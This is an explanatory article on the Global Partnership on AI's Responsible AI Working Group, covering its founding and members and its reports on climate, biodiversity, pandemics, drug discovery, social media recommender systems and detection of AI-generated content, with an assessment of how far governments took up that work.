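# The Responsible AI Working Group of the Global Partnership on AI: projects, reports and influence on governments

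## How the group was founded in 2020 and how it worked

The Responsible AI Working Group was a panel of volunteer experts that gave governments non-binding advice on developing, using and governing artificial intelligence. It was one of four expert groups of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that 14 countries and the European Union launched in June 2020. Between 2020 and 2024 the group published about thirty reports, on subjects including climate, drug discovery, social media, chatbots, gender equality and the algorithms that public agencies use. In mid-2024 GPAI merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, under the GPAI name.

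### From a Franco-Canadian panel to GPAI

Canada and France began with a more ambitious plan. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), dated 7 June, called for an international study group on AI. That December, the two countries announced a mandate for the group, named the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request. An early design from the French government also had participating countries "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions.

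At the G7 summit in Biarritz in 2019, every member except the United States backed the plan, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). The Trump administration feared that a focus on regulation would hamper American innovation. It changed its mind in May 2020, largely because it wanted a counterweight to China, and joined on its own terms. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that US officials had worked hard to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policymaking body" (quoted in Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*, 2020). The name also changed because, according to Brookings, the administration wanted no association with the IPCC.

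Fifteen founding members launched the partnership on 15 June 2020 with GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They set up working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The experts in all four groups together formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group.

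The OECD hosted a secretariat for the partnership's governments, and two national centres supported its experts. In Montreal, a centre of expertise called CEIMIA supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. In Paris, a centre run by the French computing institute Inria supported the other two groups. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes this division. Canada paid for CEIMIA and France for Inria, an arrangement that critics later blamed for some of GPAI's troubles.

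### Mandate and members

The group's mandate was broad enough to cover almost any project. It was to help people build, use and govern "human-centred" AI responsibly, in line with the UN Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets for 2030 on issues such as poverty, health and climate.

Canada and France chose the first co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila, according to *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI* (Bengio and Chatila, 2020). Bengio, who has since turned to AI safety, had founded the Montreal research institute Mila and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Chatila was a roboticist at Sorbonne University. In January 2022, Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal and a member since the group's creation, succeeded Bengio for a term running to 2024. Mila announced the change on 27 January in *Catherine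 Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022). Bengio stayed on to lead the drug discovery project.

| Year | Members | Countries | Women | Academics or scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 | 17 | 40% | 63% |
| 2022 | 64 | 25 | 40% | 65% |
| 2023 | 45, including observers | 26 | 31% | – |

The first two rows leave out observers, of whom there were 7 in 2020 and 11 in 2022. With observers included, the group shrank from 75 people in 2022 to 45 in 2023. Part of its growth between 2020 and 2022 came from absorbing a GPAI subgroup on pandemics. The 40% for 2022 may have been carried over from 2020, because the sentence that contains it in GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) matches, word for word, the one in GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020).

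The group's prominent members included Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI when he joined and later at Anthropic. The academics included Joanna Bryson and Virginia Dignum, who both work on AI ethics. Matthias Spielkamp of the watchdog AlgorithmWatch was among the few members from civil society, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell attended as an observer.

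### A year's work

The group's projects for 2023 began with a workshop on themes, which the members held in February 2022. In March they drafted proposals to fit the three priorities of GPAI's Council, on which the member governments sat: climate and biodiversity, health, and human rights. They discussed the drafts in early April and submitted the 2023 work plan on 29 April. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a Steering Committee of government representatives and experts then combined the groups' proposals into one plan. The Executive Council, where every member government had a seat, approved that plan and with it the projects.

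Two or three experts led each project, and a committee of other members advised them. CEIMIA's *Sandbox for responsible AI public procurement* lists a typical team of one CEIMIA staff member, two expert co-leads and a six-member steering committee. An outside partner often did much of the research and drafting. The group presented the results at GPAI's annual summit in November or December, when the next year's plan had already been in preparation for months. A project in the 2023 plan therefore took about twenty months from proposal to summit.

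According to GPAI's 2022 report, the experts spent 2021 defining their issues and 2022 studying them in more depth, and they planned to use 2023 for partnerships and practical trials.

### What a report committed governments to

Governments approved the list of projects but did not endorse the resulting reports. Experts took part as individuals, even when a government had nominated them, and had to declare that they had no conflict of interest. Each report carried a disclaimer that the views were the experts' own. Ministers would "welcome and discuss" the year's output and could issue a statement about it. The *Terms of Reference* state that membership created no legally binding obligations. Saying "GPAI recommends" about one of these reports overstates governments' support, because the recommendations came from a few experts, and 15 or more governments had agreed only that the topic was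 worth a project.

Publication therefore has to be distinguished from uptake, which here means that a government cited, funded, piloted or legislated what a report proposed. A minister's welcome at a summit does not count, and neither does the approval of a project, which happens before the report is written. A law that resembles one of the group's proposals suggests uptake, but some evidence of a connection is also needed, because many other organisations were proposing similar things in the same years. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, the experts themselves called it "vital that Members translate the research herein into practical action".

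### The first project: a review of 214 initiatives

The group's first task was a review of responsible AI initiatives around the world, which its members agreed to commission in August 2020. In September they put out a public call for a consultant and received nine bids. On 28 September, after two rounds of evaluation, a nine-member steering committee chose The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. The non-profit delivered its review to CEIMIA on 23 November.

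The Future Society's *Areas for future action in responsible AI* (2020) starts from a catalogue of 214 initiatives, where "initiative" covers anything from a law to a software tool or a regular conference. More than 58% came from Europe and North America and 1.4% from Africa. The team then narrowed the field in steps:

1. It scored every initiative from 0 to 5 on its potential to contribute to GPAI's objectives, and again on diversity and inclusiveness. Anything with a total below 7 out of 10 dropped out, which left 64.
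2. It researched those 64 more closely and scored them on four criteria, adding effectiveness (which included alignment with the UN goals and the OECD's AI principles) and maturity. Those above 15 out of 20 stayed in, which left 35.
3. It compared the survivors with one another and removed any that too closely resembled a higher-scoring one. That left 30.

The team sent a questionnaire to all 30 and received 25 replies. The final list ranged from the OECD's AI recommendation and New Zealand's Algorithm Charter to Open Kinyarwanda, a Rwandan language project.

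This is a weak ranking of what works. The first round ignored effectiveness, so a successful project with a narrow team could be eliminated before anyone assessed its results. Most of the 23 indicators measured resources and activities, because few of the initiatives had been running long enough to have results. The Future Society was somewhat reassured by a correlation of 0.36 between the first-round and second-round scores, but the second score included the same two criteria as the first, so some correlation was almost guaranteed. Some of the 30 initiatives also had links to the group. One was AI Commons, where an observer of the group worked, and another was a review by the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which a member chaired.

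The Future Society acknowledged other limits, such as the languages its staff could read and the few days it had to update the catalogue. It presented the 30 as a sample from which to draw lessons, and the method was reasonable for that purpose. It used the sample to identify four areas for action and make nine recommendations.

| Area for action | Recommendations to the group |
|---|---|
| Put resources into the most pressing global issues | (1) Build a systematic process for choosing issues; (2) create a committee for each chosen issue |
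| Design initiatives for impact | (3) Develop a common taxonomy and an international measurement system; (4) develop a method of impact assessment |
| Strengthen the ecosystem | (5) Create a committee on governance; (6) help initiatives coordinate; (7) train policymakers |
| Respect and champion diversity and inclusion | (8) Spread good practices; (9) work with organisations that gather input from marginalised groups |

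In its 2020 report, the group called three of these areas especially pertinent, but not the second, design for impact. Under that heading, The Future Society had criticized many initiatives for lacking clear metrics or a clear path from activity to result. The criticism was of the field at large, but it also applied to the group, a new body that planned to write non-binding reports. If the group had decided in 2020 how to track what governments did with its work, there would probably be much better evidence of its influence on them today.

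### Five committees, three projects

The group acted fastest on the recommendation about committees. It created five, covering these topics: drug discovery and open science; climate change and biodiversity; education; the governance and transparency of social media; and governance issues in general. These match The Future Society's proposals exactly, but the influence probably ran both ways, because the co-chairs had raised the idea of internal committees on 5 October, three weeks before the members saw a draft of the review.

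Two of the committees had their own projects within a year. After talks with GPAI's Steering Committee and Council, the group made climate and social media its priorities for 2021 and worked on drug discovery jointly with the pandemic subgroup, according to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021). The general governance committee got no project of its own that year, although later work on public-sector algorithms covered similar themes. The education committee had planned to look at AI in teaching, assessment and school management, but the OECD's web page *Working Group on Responsible AI*, which lists the group's reports from 2020 to 2024, includes none on education. The co-chairs' only comment in 2021 was the general remark that "prioritisation is hard".

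### Who did the work

The experts were unpaid and had to find funding for their own travel. GPAI expected six to eight hours a month from each of them. For 30 people, that comes to 180 to 240 hours a month, a little more than one full-time employee works, but split among many people. The Future Society, by contrast, listed a project team of five and three advisers. The volunteers and others left over 400 comments on the drafts of a catalogue of 214 initiatives, but the volunteers could hardly have compiled it themselves in eight weeks.

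Outside partners also brought knowledge that the group lacked. The 2021 climate roadmap was largely the work of David Rolnick, Priya Donti, Lynn Kaack and Peter Clutton-Brock, from two organisations that specialise in AI and climate. Lawyers from New Zealand's Brainbox Institute handled the legal part of the social media project.

The drawback is that a contractor can end up shaping the agenda as well as serving it. Nicolas Miailhe's career within GPAI shows how close the two roles could be. Miailhe, The Future Society's co-founder and president, was research director of the 2020 review, which recommended a committee on climate. By 2021 he was an observer of the group and was leading its climate project with Chatila, according to the OECD's *GPAI's Responsible AI Working Group work in 2021* (2021). He still held both positions in 2022, and he later became a GPAI expert. Under the rules of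 November 2022, observers took no part in a working group's decisions, which makes an observer an odd choice to lead a project.

None of this is evidence of favouritism. The Future Society won its contract in an open competition, and nine members supervised its work. The co-chairs were already thinking about committees before The Future Society had drafted anything. When the climate project needed a contractor, the group advertised again, with a deadline of 18 June 2021. Climate Change AI and the Centre for AI and Climate produced the roadmap that followed.

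## Reports on climate, biodiversity, pandemics and drug discovery, 2020 to 2024

### The 2021 climate roadmap

The climate roadmap, *Climate Change and AI* (Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues, 2021), came out on 8 November 2021 at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow (Climate Change AI, 2021). It made 48 recommendations on how governments could help people use AI against climate change and limit the harm that AI itself does to the climate. The team drew on its own earlier research, tested its main points with 50 experts at a workshop, and revised the text, overseen by a GPAI steering group.

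The report described four ways in which AI can help. It can extract information from raw data, such as signs of deforestation in satellite images. It can improve forecasts, such as how much solar power will reach the grid in the next few minutes. It can optimise complicated systems, such as the heating of a large building. It can also speed up science by suggesting battery materials or approximating the slowest parts of a climate model. In one case study, Britain's electricity system operator doubled the accuracy of its demand forecasts. In another, a system from the engineering firm Arup made buildings 10 to 30% more energy-efficient. The authors found their cases through an open call and favoured mature technologies, so these figures are probably better than a typical project would achieve.

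They also described three kinds of harm. Training and running AI models takes electricity and hardware. Some applications serve polluting industries. According to a market forecast cited in the report, AI and similar techniques would contribute $425 billion to fossil fuel profits by 2025. AI can also change how societies behave. Self-driving cars might use less fuel per kilometre, but if they make driving easier, people may drive more and total emissions could rise.

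Clutton-Brock and colleagues thought it plausible that the uses of AI did more damage than the computing. They argued that computing got more attention partly because it is easier to measure, and partly because some companies may prefer to discuss efficient data centres rather than their work for oil producers. They had little data, since data centre operators did not publish AI's share of their load. They also wrote a year before ChatGPT's release, so their comparison may not hold today.

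| Aim | Theme | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support AI for climate action | Data and digital infrastructure | 6 | Set up data task forces in key sectors |
| | Research and innovation funding | 8 | Choose projects for their climate impact, not their technology |
| | Deployment | 5 | Put AI experts in government climate teams |
| Reduce AI's harm to the climate | Reducing negative impacts | 4 | Stop funding AI that runs counter to climate goals |
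| Build skills and institutions | Responsible AI | 3 | Pay civil society participants for their time on task forces |
| | Assessing AI's impact | 5 | Require reporting of life-cycle emissions |
| | Capacity building | 8 | Second AI experts to climate-relevant industries |
| | International collaboration | 9 | Pool data on cross-border problems |

The report focuses mainly on useful applications of AI. Only 4 of its 48 recommendations aim directly at reducing harm, and another 5 concern measuring AI's effects.

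One of the more concrete proposals is to set up a data task force for each of six areas: energy, transport, land use, industry, buildings and climate science. Researchers who want to apply AI to electricity grids, for example, often struggle to find out what data exist, who holds them and under what licence. Each task force would work out what data climate action needs, compare that with what is available, check the technical standards and the incentives for sharing, and propose regulation where companies have too little reason to share. The proposal was modelled on the UK's Energy Data Taskforce, which reported in 2019.

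Another proposal was for governments to buy AI and computing only from companies with a net-zero target for all three "scopes" of emissions, and to make those companies ask the same of their own suppliers. Companies usually divide their emissions into these scopes: direct emissions (scope 1), emissions from the energy they buy (scope 2), and everything else in their supply chain and the use of their products (scope 3). A company that rents cloud computing instead of running its own servers can shift the resulting emissions into scope 3, where regulation is often looser. The report also recommended that emissions reporting and carbon prices cover cloud computing properly.

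They advised governments to fund research into making AI more energy-efficient mainly from AI budgets. They reasoned that AI researchers were already working on efficiency, so climate funding might add little.

The report's influence is hard to trace because several of these ideas came from governments. The UK already had its energy data task force and was asking suppliers for net-zero commitments. The United States, Sweden, Austria and Germany had announced funding for AI in climate or environmental work, including about $170 million from Germany. A government that later set up a similar programme might have got the idea from any of these countries rather than from the report.

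Chatila and Miailhe acknowledged in their foreword that the report was "not a delivery plan". Further work was supposed to include a framework for measuring progress, according to *A responsible AI strategy for climate action*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The article also refers to the report's "adoption" at GPAI's Paris summit that November, which is misleading because governments had not endorsed it.

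### Measuring AI's footprint and preparing electricity companies

In 2022 the group began to carry out parts of the roadmap itself, through its project on climate and biodiversity, RAISE (Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment). RAISE's experts advised on an OECD report about AI's environmental footprint. The OECD distinguished between the direct effects of computing equipment, from manufacture to disposal, and the indirect effects of AI applications. The direct effects are mostly negative, but the indirect effects can be positive or negative, since AI can help run a cleaner electricity grid or encourage people to consume more.

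GPAI listed five gaps in measurement that the footprint report had identified:

1. There are no adequate standards for measuring whether AI is sustainable.
2. Countries and companies collect too little data on the effects of AI computing and applications.
3. It is difficult to separate AI from other computing that uses the same equipment.
4. Measurement needs to go beyond operational energy use and greenhouse gases, to resources such as water and raw materials.
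5. Environmental transparency and equity need to improve everywhere.

Clutton-Brock and colleagues had raised the first three problems in 2021. Standards were still a problem in November 2023, when GPAI's *Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment* (2023) proposed a 2024 project on standards that would go beyond energy and carbon. By then the draft of the EU's AI Act already referred to a format for disclosing energy consumption. Experts at a RAISE workshop suggested that GPAI and the OECD could help calibrate the requirements once the EU had settled the format.

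RAISE also wrote a self-assessment for electricity companies, many of which were not ready to use AI. It has five themes:

- **Opportunities:** make an inventory of places where AI could help cut emissions.
- **Human capacity:** train executives to buy and manage AI, and teach data scientists how the electricity sector works.
- **Data:** invest in collecting, cleaning, labelling and sharing data.
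- **Digital infrastructure:** choose between in-house computers and the cloud, first for pilot projects and then for wider use.
- **Governance:** set principles and processes for managing AI's risks.

This advice is sensible but fairly generic, and most of it would apply to a bank or a hospital. It was also aimed at companies, so the best test of its influence would be whether any of them used it.

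GPAI published the electricity guidance first because companies were urgently looking for ways to save energy. It promised three more booklets, on transport, agriculture and foundation industries, in the months after its November 2022 summit. A year later GPAI listed "AI readiness guidance booklets for net-zero" among RAISE's publications and named all four sectors. But it linked only to RAISE's general project page, so it is unclear whether all four booklets had come out.

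### Cooperation with the UN's science panels

RAISE also wanted a "structured cooperation program" with the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES. It had hoped to hold an exploratory workshop with both in early 2023, but the four-hour online workshop took place on 4 August. The list of 37 participating organisations, which counts Mexico's forest commission twice, includes both panels, Natural Resources Canada, Poland's digital ministry and the US Forest Service.

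Much of the discussion was about data. Participants wanted more sharing, but they also wanted communities to control data about themselves and their land, and they agreed that balancing the two needed more work. They also suggested uses for generative AI, such as summarising climate research, checking facts and proposing new materials for laboratories to test. They thought experts would still have to check the output where accuracy was crucial.

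The plans that came out of the workshop involved IPBES but not the IPCC. RAISE would present its work to an IPBES expert panel, hold first meetings to "create a common language", and draw up a joint work plan. At the end of 2023, RAISE had contacts with both IPBES and the IPCC, but not yet the programme it had wanted.

### Biodiversity

RAISE's biodiversity report covered a less developed field. Most AI tools for conservation identify species or landscapes in images from satellites and automatic cameras. They help conservationists see what is disappearing, but are less useful for finding out who or what is responsible. Clutton-Brock, Ament and colleagues (2022), in *Biodiversity and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an international database, pools only records of where species occur. Changes in land use account for about half of biodiversity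 loss since 1970, so information about farming, logging and mining matters a great deal.

The authors therefore proposed an international task force on data about the causes of biodiversity loss. They wanted governments to adopt existing tools such as Global Fishing Watch, which monitors fishing vessels, and to require open data from the riskiest supply chains. They also proposed "Biodiversity Policy AI Labs" around the world, where policymakers and AI experts would design and evaluate policies together. They recognised that insight from AI into the causes of loss would be "insufficient on its own to drive change", because powerful economic and political interests often benefit from the destruction.

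They sorted the risks into three types. Impact risks arise when AI adds nothing, gives wrong results or serves as greenwashing. Social risks include greater inequality, violations of communities' data rights and the persecution of environmental activists. Environmental risks arise when AI makes a destructive business more efficient or encourages people to buy more. The additional monitoring they called for also carries risks, because leaked data could endanger protected species. Their answer included technical methods such as federated learning, which lets developers train a model on data held in many places without gathering the data together.

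The group planned to circulate a draft before the UN biodiversity conference in Montreal in December 2022. On the project's web page, *Artificial intelligence for biodiversity preservation*, CEIMIA invites GPAI's member governments to help put the recommendations into practice but names none that has done so. This is weak evidence about whether any government has acted, because organisations often leave old project pages unchanged.

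### UK money and a partnership with Toulouse

The best evidence of government uptake for RAISE is the United Kingdom's funding of a data catalogue. The 2021 roadmap had suggested that GPAI's members jointly fund an international catalogue of climate-relevant data, models and software. In 2022 GPAI reported "significant funding from the United Kingdom to develop a data catalogue for net zero", though this money came from one government rather than from the members jointly.

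It is less clear what the money produced. GPAI did not give the amount in its 2022 announcement. In November 2023 it wrote that RAISE was "exploring the concept of a net-zero data space" with the UK, which sounds like an earlier stage than developing a catalogue. CEIMIA's *Building a net zero data space for AI applications*, an undated project page, describes a catalogue still in development and asks governments for data, money or help in kind. CEIMIA planned to track the catalogue's traffic and data requests, and to survey users about whether it had led to new climate projects, which would be much better measures of success than publication alone.

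CEIMIA's partner on the catalogue was the Centre for AI and Climate, where its named collaborator was Peter Clutton-Brock, the roadmap's first lead author. His involvement means that the project's existence is not a sign of outside interest in the recommendation, although the UK's funding is.

The other partnership that GPAI reported in 2022 was a planned pilot with the City of Toulouse to demonstrate AI for sustainable transport. GPAI also wrote that several member countries had committed to fund RAISE projects, but it named only the UK. In its own report that year, the working group wrote only that several countries had "expressed high interest".

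GPAI listed these plans under "impact", a heading it also used for simply delivering a report. Under the same heading, it said RAISE had "anchored" its climate report in institutions such as the UN Environment Programme and Brookings, neither of which is a government.

### Pandemic response

GPAI set up a separate subgroup on AI and pandemic response in July 2020 and merged it into the Responsible AI group in February 2022. The subgroup first commissioned a catalogue of AI projects that might help against COVID-19. In its 2020 report, it found that such projects commonly ran into legal, ethical and data-access problems (GPAI, 2021). It then picked out the projects with the most potential to grow and began turning the catalogue into an online repository that it could keep up to date.

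Many of the projects in the catalogue dealt with non-pharmaceutical interventions, such as border controls, home isolation, testing and masks. Different teams had modelled different things, such as the chance that an infected traveller would start an outbreak or the effect of mask-wearing on the spread of the virus. The group saw a chance to combine the models into a tool for governments, and invited the teams to a workshop in 2022. Five modelling groups agreed to develop the tool together. The project's supporters included the COVID-19 International Modelling Consortium, Covid Modelling Aotearoa in New Zealand and Carnegie Mellon University Africa.

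GPAI set out the plan as follows:

1. Bring together models of interventions from around the world.
2. Put them into a common framework that automatically adjusts each model's parameters until its output best fits the available data.
3. Use the adjusted models to estimate the effect of each intervention, alone and in combination.
4. Add the economic effects.
5. Test the process on data from sub-Saharan African countries.

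Calibration is the crucial step because models built in different countries start from different assumptions, and a health ministry using a model that has not been fitted to local conditions can get precise but wrong advice. Even a model that fits past data well may predict poorly, because new variants and changes in behaviour can alter how a disease spreads. Adding economic costs makes the tool more relevant to ministers, who have to weigh infections against lost income.

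By the end of 2022 the group had a design and willing partners. GPAI planned to finish the technical work in 2023 and "potentially" deploy the tool after that. GPAI listed the catalogue, the repository and the start of the collaboration as the project's achievements up to then, but did not mention any government using them to make a decision.

### Drug discovery

Bengio and Alice Oh, a computer scientist at the South Korean university KAIST, led the drug discovery project, which began jointly with the pandemic subgroup. More than 25 experts met about once a month between May and September 2021 to advise on the first report.

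*Artificial Intelligence for Public Good Drug Discovery* (Cohen and Layne, 2021) began with a market failure. Companies avoid drugs that are valuable to society but unlikely to make much money, because developing a new drug takes roughly 10 to 12 years and costs about $2.6 billion, by the estimates the paper cited. New antibiotics are an important example. Bacteria are evolving resistance to existing ones, yet very few chemically new drugs against gram-negative bacteria, a large group, had entered clinical trials in 50 years. The paper cited an estimate that drug-resistant infections could kill 10 million people a year by 2050 if nothing changed.

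AI could make the search for new drugs cheaper. A model trained on known molecules and their toxicity can estimate how toxic a new one would be, and other models can generate candidates with the desired properties. But such models need a lot of data, and companies have little reason to share theirs because doing so helps their competitors, even if everyone would make faster progress if all of them shared. Bengio called this a "failure of the principle of profit maximization by individual actors" in the Science|Business article *AI-assisted drug discovery held back by private sector secrecy on datasets*.

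In their report, Cohen and Layne identified two limits on what AI could do on its own. Models become less reliable on molecules unlike those in their training data, which is a problem when the aim is to find new classes of antibiotics. Discovery is also only part of the delay: finding the first COVID-19 drug candidate took a couple of months, but completing the trials took eight. Cheaper discovery also leaves the market failure in place, because a company may still not earn enough from the finished drug. Cohen and Layne accepted this, and wanted governments to intervene at every stage from research to distribution.

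The project made six recommendations to governments:

1. Fund academic research on AI for drug discovery, especially where companies invest too little.
2. Give organisations that develop drugs incentives to build up their AI capacity.
3. Use public procurement to turn academic prototypes into industrial processes and better drugs.
4. Offer financial incentives for promising drugs when companies would not otherwise pay for clinical trials.
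5. Coordinate these policies internationally, share knowledge with poorer countries and make the resulting drugs affordable there.
6. Create a permanent international non-profit organisation, or fund an existing one, to coordinate the work and manage projects from discovery to deployment.

The last recommendation was the most ambitious, since it required governments to agree on a long-term budget and on who would control it.

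In 2022 the project team took its ideas to governments, companies, health organisations and investors. *AI for Public Good Drug Discovery* (Cohen and Layne, 2022) reported that G7 countries ranked antimicrobial resistance among their top three priorities, and that their finance ministers had committed to supporting drug research in this area. Public-sector feedback favoured a mix of "push" incentives, such as research grants, and "pull" incentives, such as a promise to buy a successful drug. This was encouraging support for the goal, but it did not commit anyone to the group's proposals.

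Companies told the team that existing open datasets were often out of date, poor in quality or unsuited to their needs, so drug developers had to create their own. Open data would therefore have to become much better as well as more plentiful. Small biotech companies needed a lot of money up front, but venture capital funds generally wanted returns sooner than drug development could provide them. International health organisations warned that donors were hard to coordinate, and objected that poorer countries often supplied data without sharing in the benefits.

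The team responded with what it called a "moonshot", which was more modest than the permanent organisation in that it would connect existing non-profits, such as the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, with universities and companies that had AI expertise. Those non-profits already worked on drugs that the market neglected, but many lacked technical skills. The team planned to seek support in Canada first while talking to possible partners abroad. Once enough countries were interested, it would run a pilot with an international health institution. It was also studying whether Canada could copy BARDA, the US agency that funds the development of drugs and vaccines for health emergencies.

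These were still plans in October 2022. A month later, the Responsible AI group named RAISE and the social media project as the two it would continue in 2023, and left out drug discovery. The drug discovery work may still have continued, because the list also left out the pandemic modelling, which GPAI's experts expected to continue. CEIMIA's *Artificial intelligence for drug discovery*, an undated project page, still describes the international non-profit partnership in the future tense.

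## From social media feeds to generative AI, 2021 to 2026

The group's social media project first examined whether the feeds on platforms such as Facebook and YouTube push people towards harmful content. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa led the project. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, they also began asking how people can tell whether a machine produced what they are reading. Project members later said that their answer had become part of EU law.

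### Why outsiders struggle to measure a feed

A recommender system is the AI that chooses which items each user sees, and in what order. It learns from what people click on, but people can only click on what it shows them. In theory, this loop could gradually lead someone towards extreme material. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of whether this happens and found that some reported significant harm, some small effects and some no effect.

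They thought the methods were largely to blame. Nearly all the studies came from researchers outside the companies, who could not change the recommender system and see what happened.

| Outside method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Compare whole populations | Other differences between them may explain the result |
| Record volunteers' browsing | Volunteers may not be typical users |
| Use the platform's public data tools | They show generic recommendations, not personalised ones |
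| Send robot accounts through the site | Robots are not people |

Companies avoid these problems by running A/B tests. They randomly assign users to groups, give each group a different version of the system, and compare how the groups behave. Because assignment is random, the version is the only systematic difference between large groups. Companies mostly use these tests to increase engagement, and the project wanted governments to persuade them to measure harm in the same way.

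The claim that only companies can run such experiments was a little too strong. Researchers have since used browser extensions to reorder volunteers' feeds at random, which is a real experiment and doesn't need the platform's permission. But this method relies on volunteers and tests the researchers' changes rather than the company's own alternatives.

### The proposed study

The project chose terrorist and violent extremist content as its subject because governments and companies were already cooperating on it. After the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, they had formed the Christchurch Call, an initiative to eliminate such content online. Knott and colleagues proposed a study in New Zealand that would work roughly as follows:

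1. A government and a company agree on the question, the method and the form in which they will publish the results.
2. An outside researcher joins the company's engineers under a non-disclosure agreement.
3. The company picks an A/B test that it is running on New Zealand users anyway, so the study changes nobody's feed.
4. The team adds measures of how users in each group relate to extremist content.
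5. It compares the groups and publishes the averages in a scientific paper. The paper reveals nothing about individual users or the algorithm's design, and the outside researcher vouches that the study took place as described.

The fourth step is the hardest. One option is to count searches for extremist content, or views of items that the platform only later recognised as extremist. These "endpoint" measures track the behaviour governments care about, but that behaviour is rare. If 1 user in 10,000 searches for extremist content and each group has 100,000 users, one version of the system might produce 10 searchers and the other 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The problem is worse in a country of about five million people.

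The other option is to measure behaviour that might lead to extremism, such as viewing borderline content. A classifier could score everything a user engages with from 0 (unrelated to extremism) to 1 (extremist content). Far more people would score above 0, so the study could detect smaller effects. But if one group averages 0.1 and the other 0.2, it isn't obvious that anyone in the second group is closer to terrorism.

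The authors suggested two ways to check. A company could use its old logs to fit a Cox regression, a statistical model doctors use to estimate how treatments affect the rate of an outcome such as death. Here the model would estimate how much a higher score raises the rate at which users reach a set level of engagement with extremist content. Alternatively, researchers could test whether the recommender system has the same effect all along the scale. If it moves people from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.5 to 0.6, it might also move them from 0.9 to 1.

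The second check is much weaker. Platforms demote borderline content and remove extremist content, so a recommender system probably behaves differently near the top of the scale. The Cox model deals with the endpoint directly, but it needs enough users who reached that endpoint, and a company could also use its predictions of radicalisation for surveillance. The paper proposed the model only for validating measures and left open whether a company could build it safely.

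### From a company pilot to EU data rules

Before the report came out, New Zealand's government approached a social media company, unnamed in the report, and arranged a meeting between the company's engineers and the project team. This is better evidence of government interest than there is for most of the group's projects, though the government was acting as a partner in the project rather than responding to a finished report.

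The project spent the following year trying to run the study inside one or more companies, according to GPAI's report for the November 2022 summit, *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*. CEIMIA's *Governance and Human Rights* says the attempt "manifested some challenges". The project then turned to EU regulation.

In September 2022, the governments of New Zealand and the United States announced a related pilot under the Christchurch Call with Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. OpenMined's software lets outsiders run queries on a company's data and receive only approved answers, without placing a researcher inside the company. Elon Musk bought Twitter a month later and cut much of its staff. OpenMined later tested the approach with LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the video site Dailymotion. Those trials tested whether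 outside access could work, a step that comes before studying whether feeds radicalise people.

The EU's Digital Services Act offered a way to get data without relying on companies' goodwill. In 2021, Knott and colleagues noted that the draft Act would let the European Commission demand data on the testing of recommender systems, and they presented their study as a way to work out which data to request. In 2023, the project planned to work with EU bodies on the Act's audit and transparency requirements.

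Detailed rules on researchers' access took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can now request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society in the EU. The rules list A/B test results as an example. This is close to what the project wanted, but researchers can't add new measures to an old test. If the company recorded only clicks and viewing time, researchers may learn nothing about extremism from the results. Detailed logs would help, because researchers could search them for items the platform later identified as extremist, an approach the project suggested in 2021.

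The mention of A/B tests is weak evidence of the project's influence, because A/B tests are the obvious thing for a researcher to request and many others also wanted access to platforms' internal data.

### Labelling political hate speech in India

Any such study also needs a definition of harmful content. In 2021 the project argued that communities in each country should write their own definitions, and that the people who suffer most from the content should have the most say. It tested a consultation in New Zealand, then began a pilot on political hate speech in India, where its members included Subhadip Basu of Jadavpur University in Kolkata.

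The Indian team collected tweets about electoral politics and had several people from diverse backgrounds label each one. *Towards a crowdsourced framework for online hate speech moderation* presented the data set as a proof of concept. Platforms could use such labels to train classifiers, then show harmful posts to fewer people instead of deleting them. The team planned to add memes and posts that mix English with Hindi or Bengali. It published an update, GPAI's *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers*, in October 2024.

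Using several annotators shows where people disagree, which a single moderator's decision would hide, but someone still has to turn the disagreement into a decision. If most annotators find a post harmless and the few from the group it targets find it hateful, averaging their ratings favours the majority. That conflicts with the principle that the people most affected should have the most say, so a platform would have to decide how much weight to give the targeted group's ratings.

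### A detector for every new model

In July 2023 the project's paper *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a law on foundation models, the large, adaptable models behind chatbots and image generators. Before releasing a new state-of-the-art model, a developer would have to demonstrate that it could reliably detect the model's output. The developer would also have to give the public a free tool for checking whether the model had produced all or part of a given item.

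The authors wanted teachers to be able to tell who had written an essay, platforms to spot disinformation campaigns, and police to counter phishing. Developers would benefit too, because a model that trains on its own output can deteriorate. The authors did not think using AI to write was wrong in itself.

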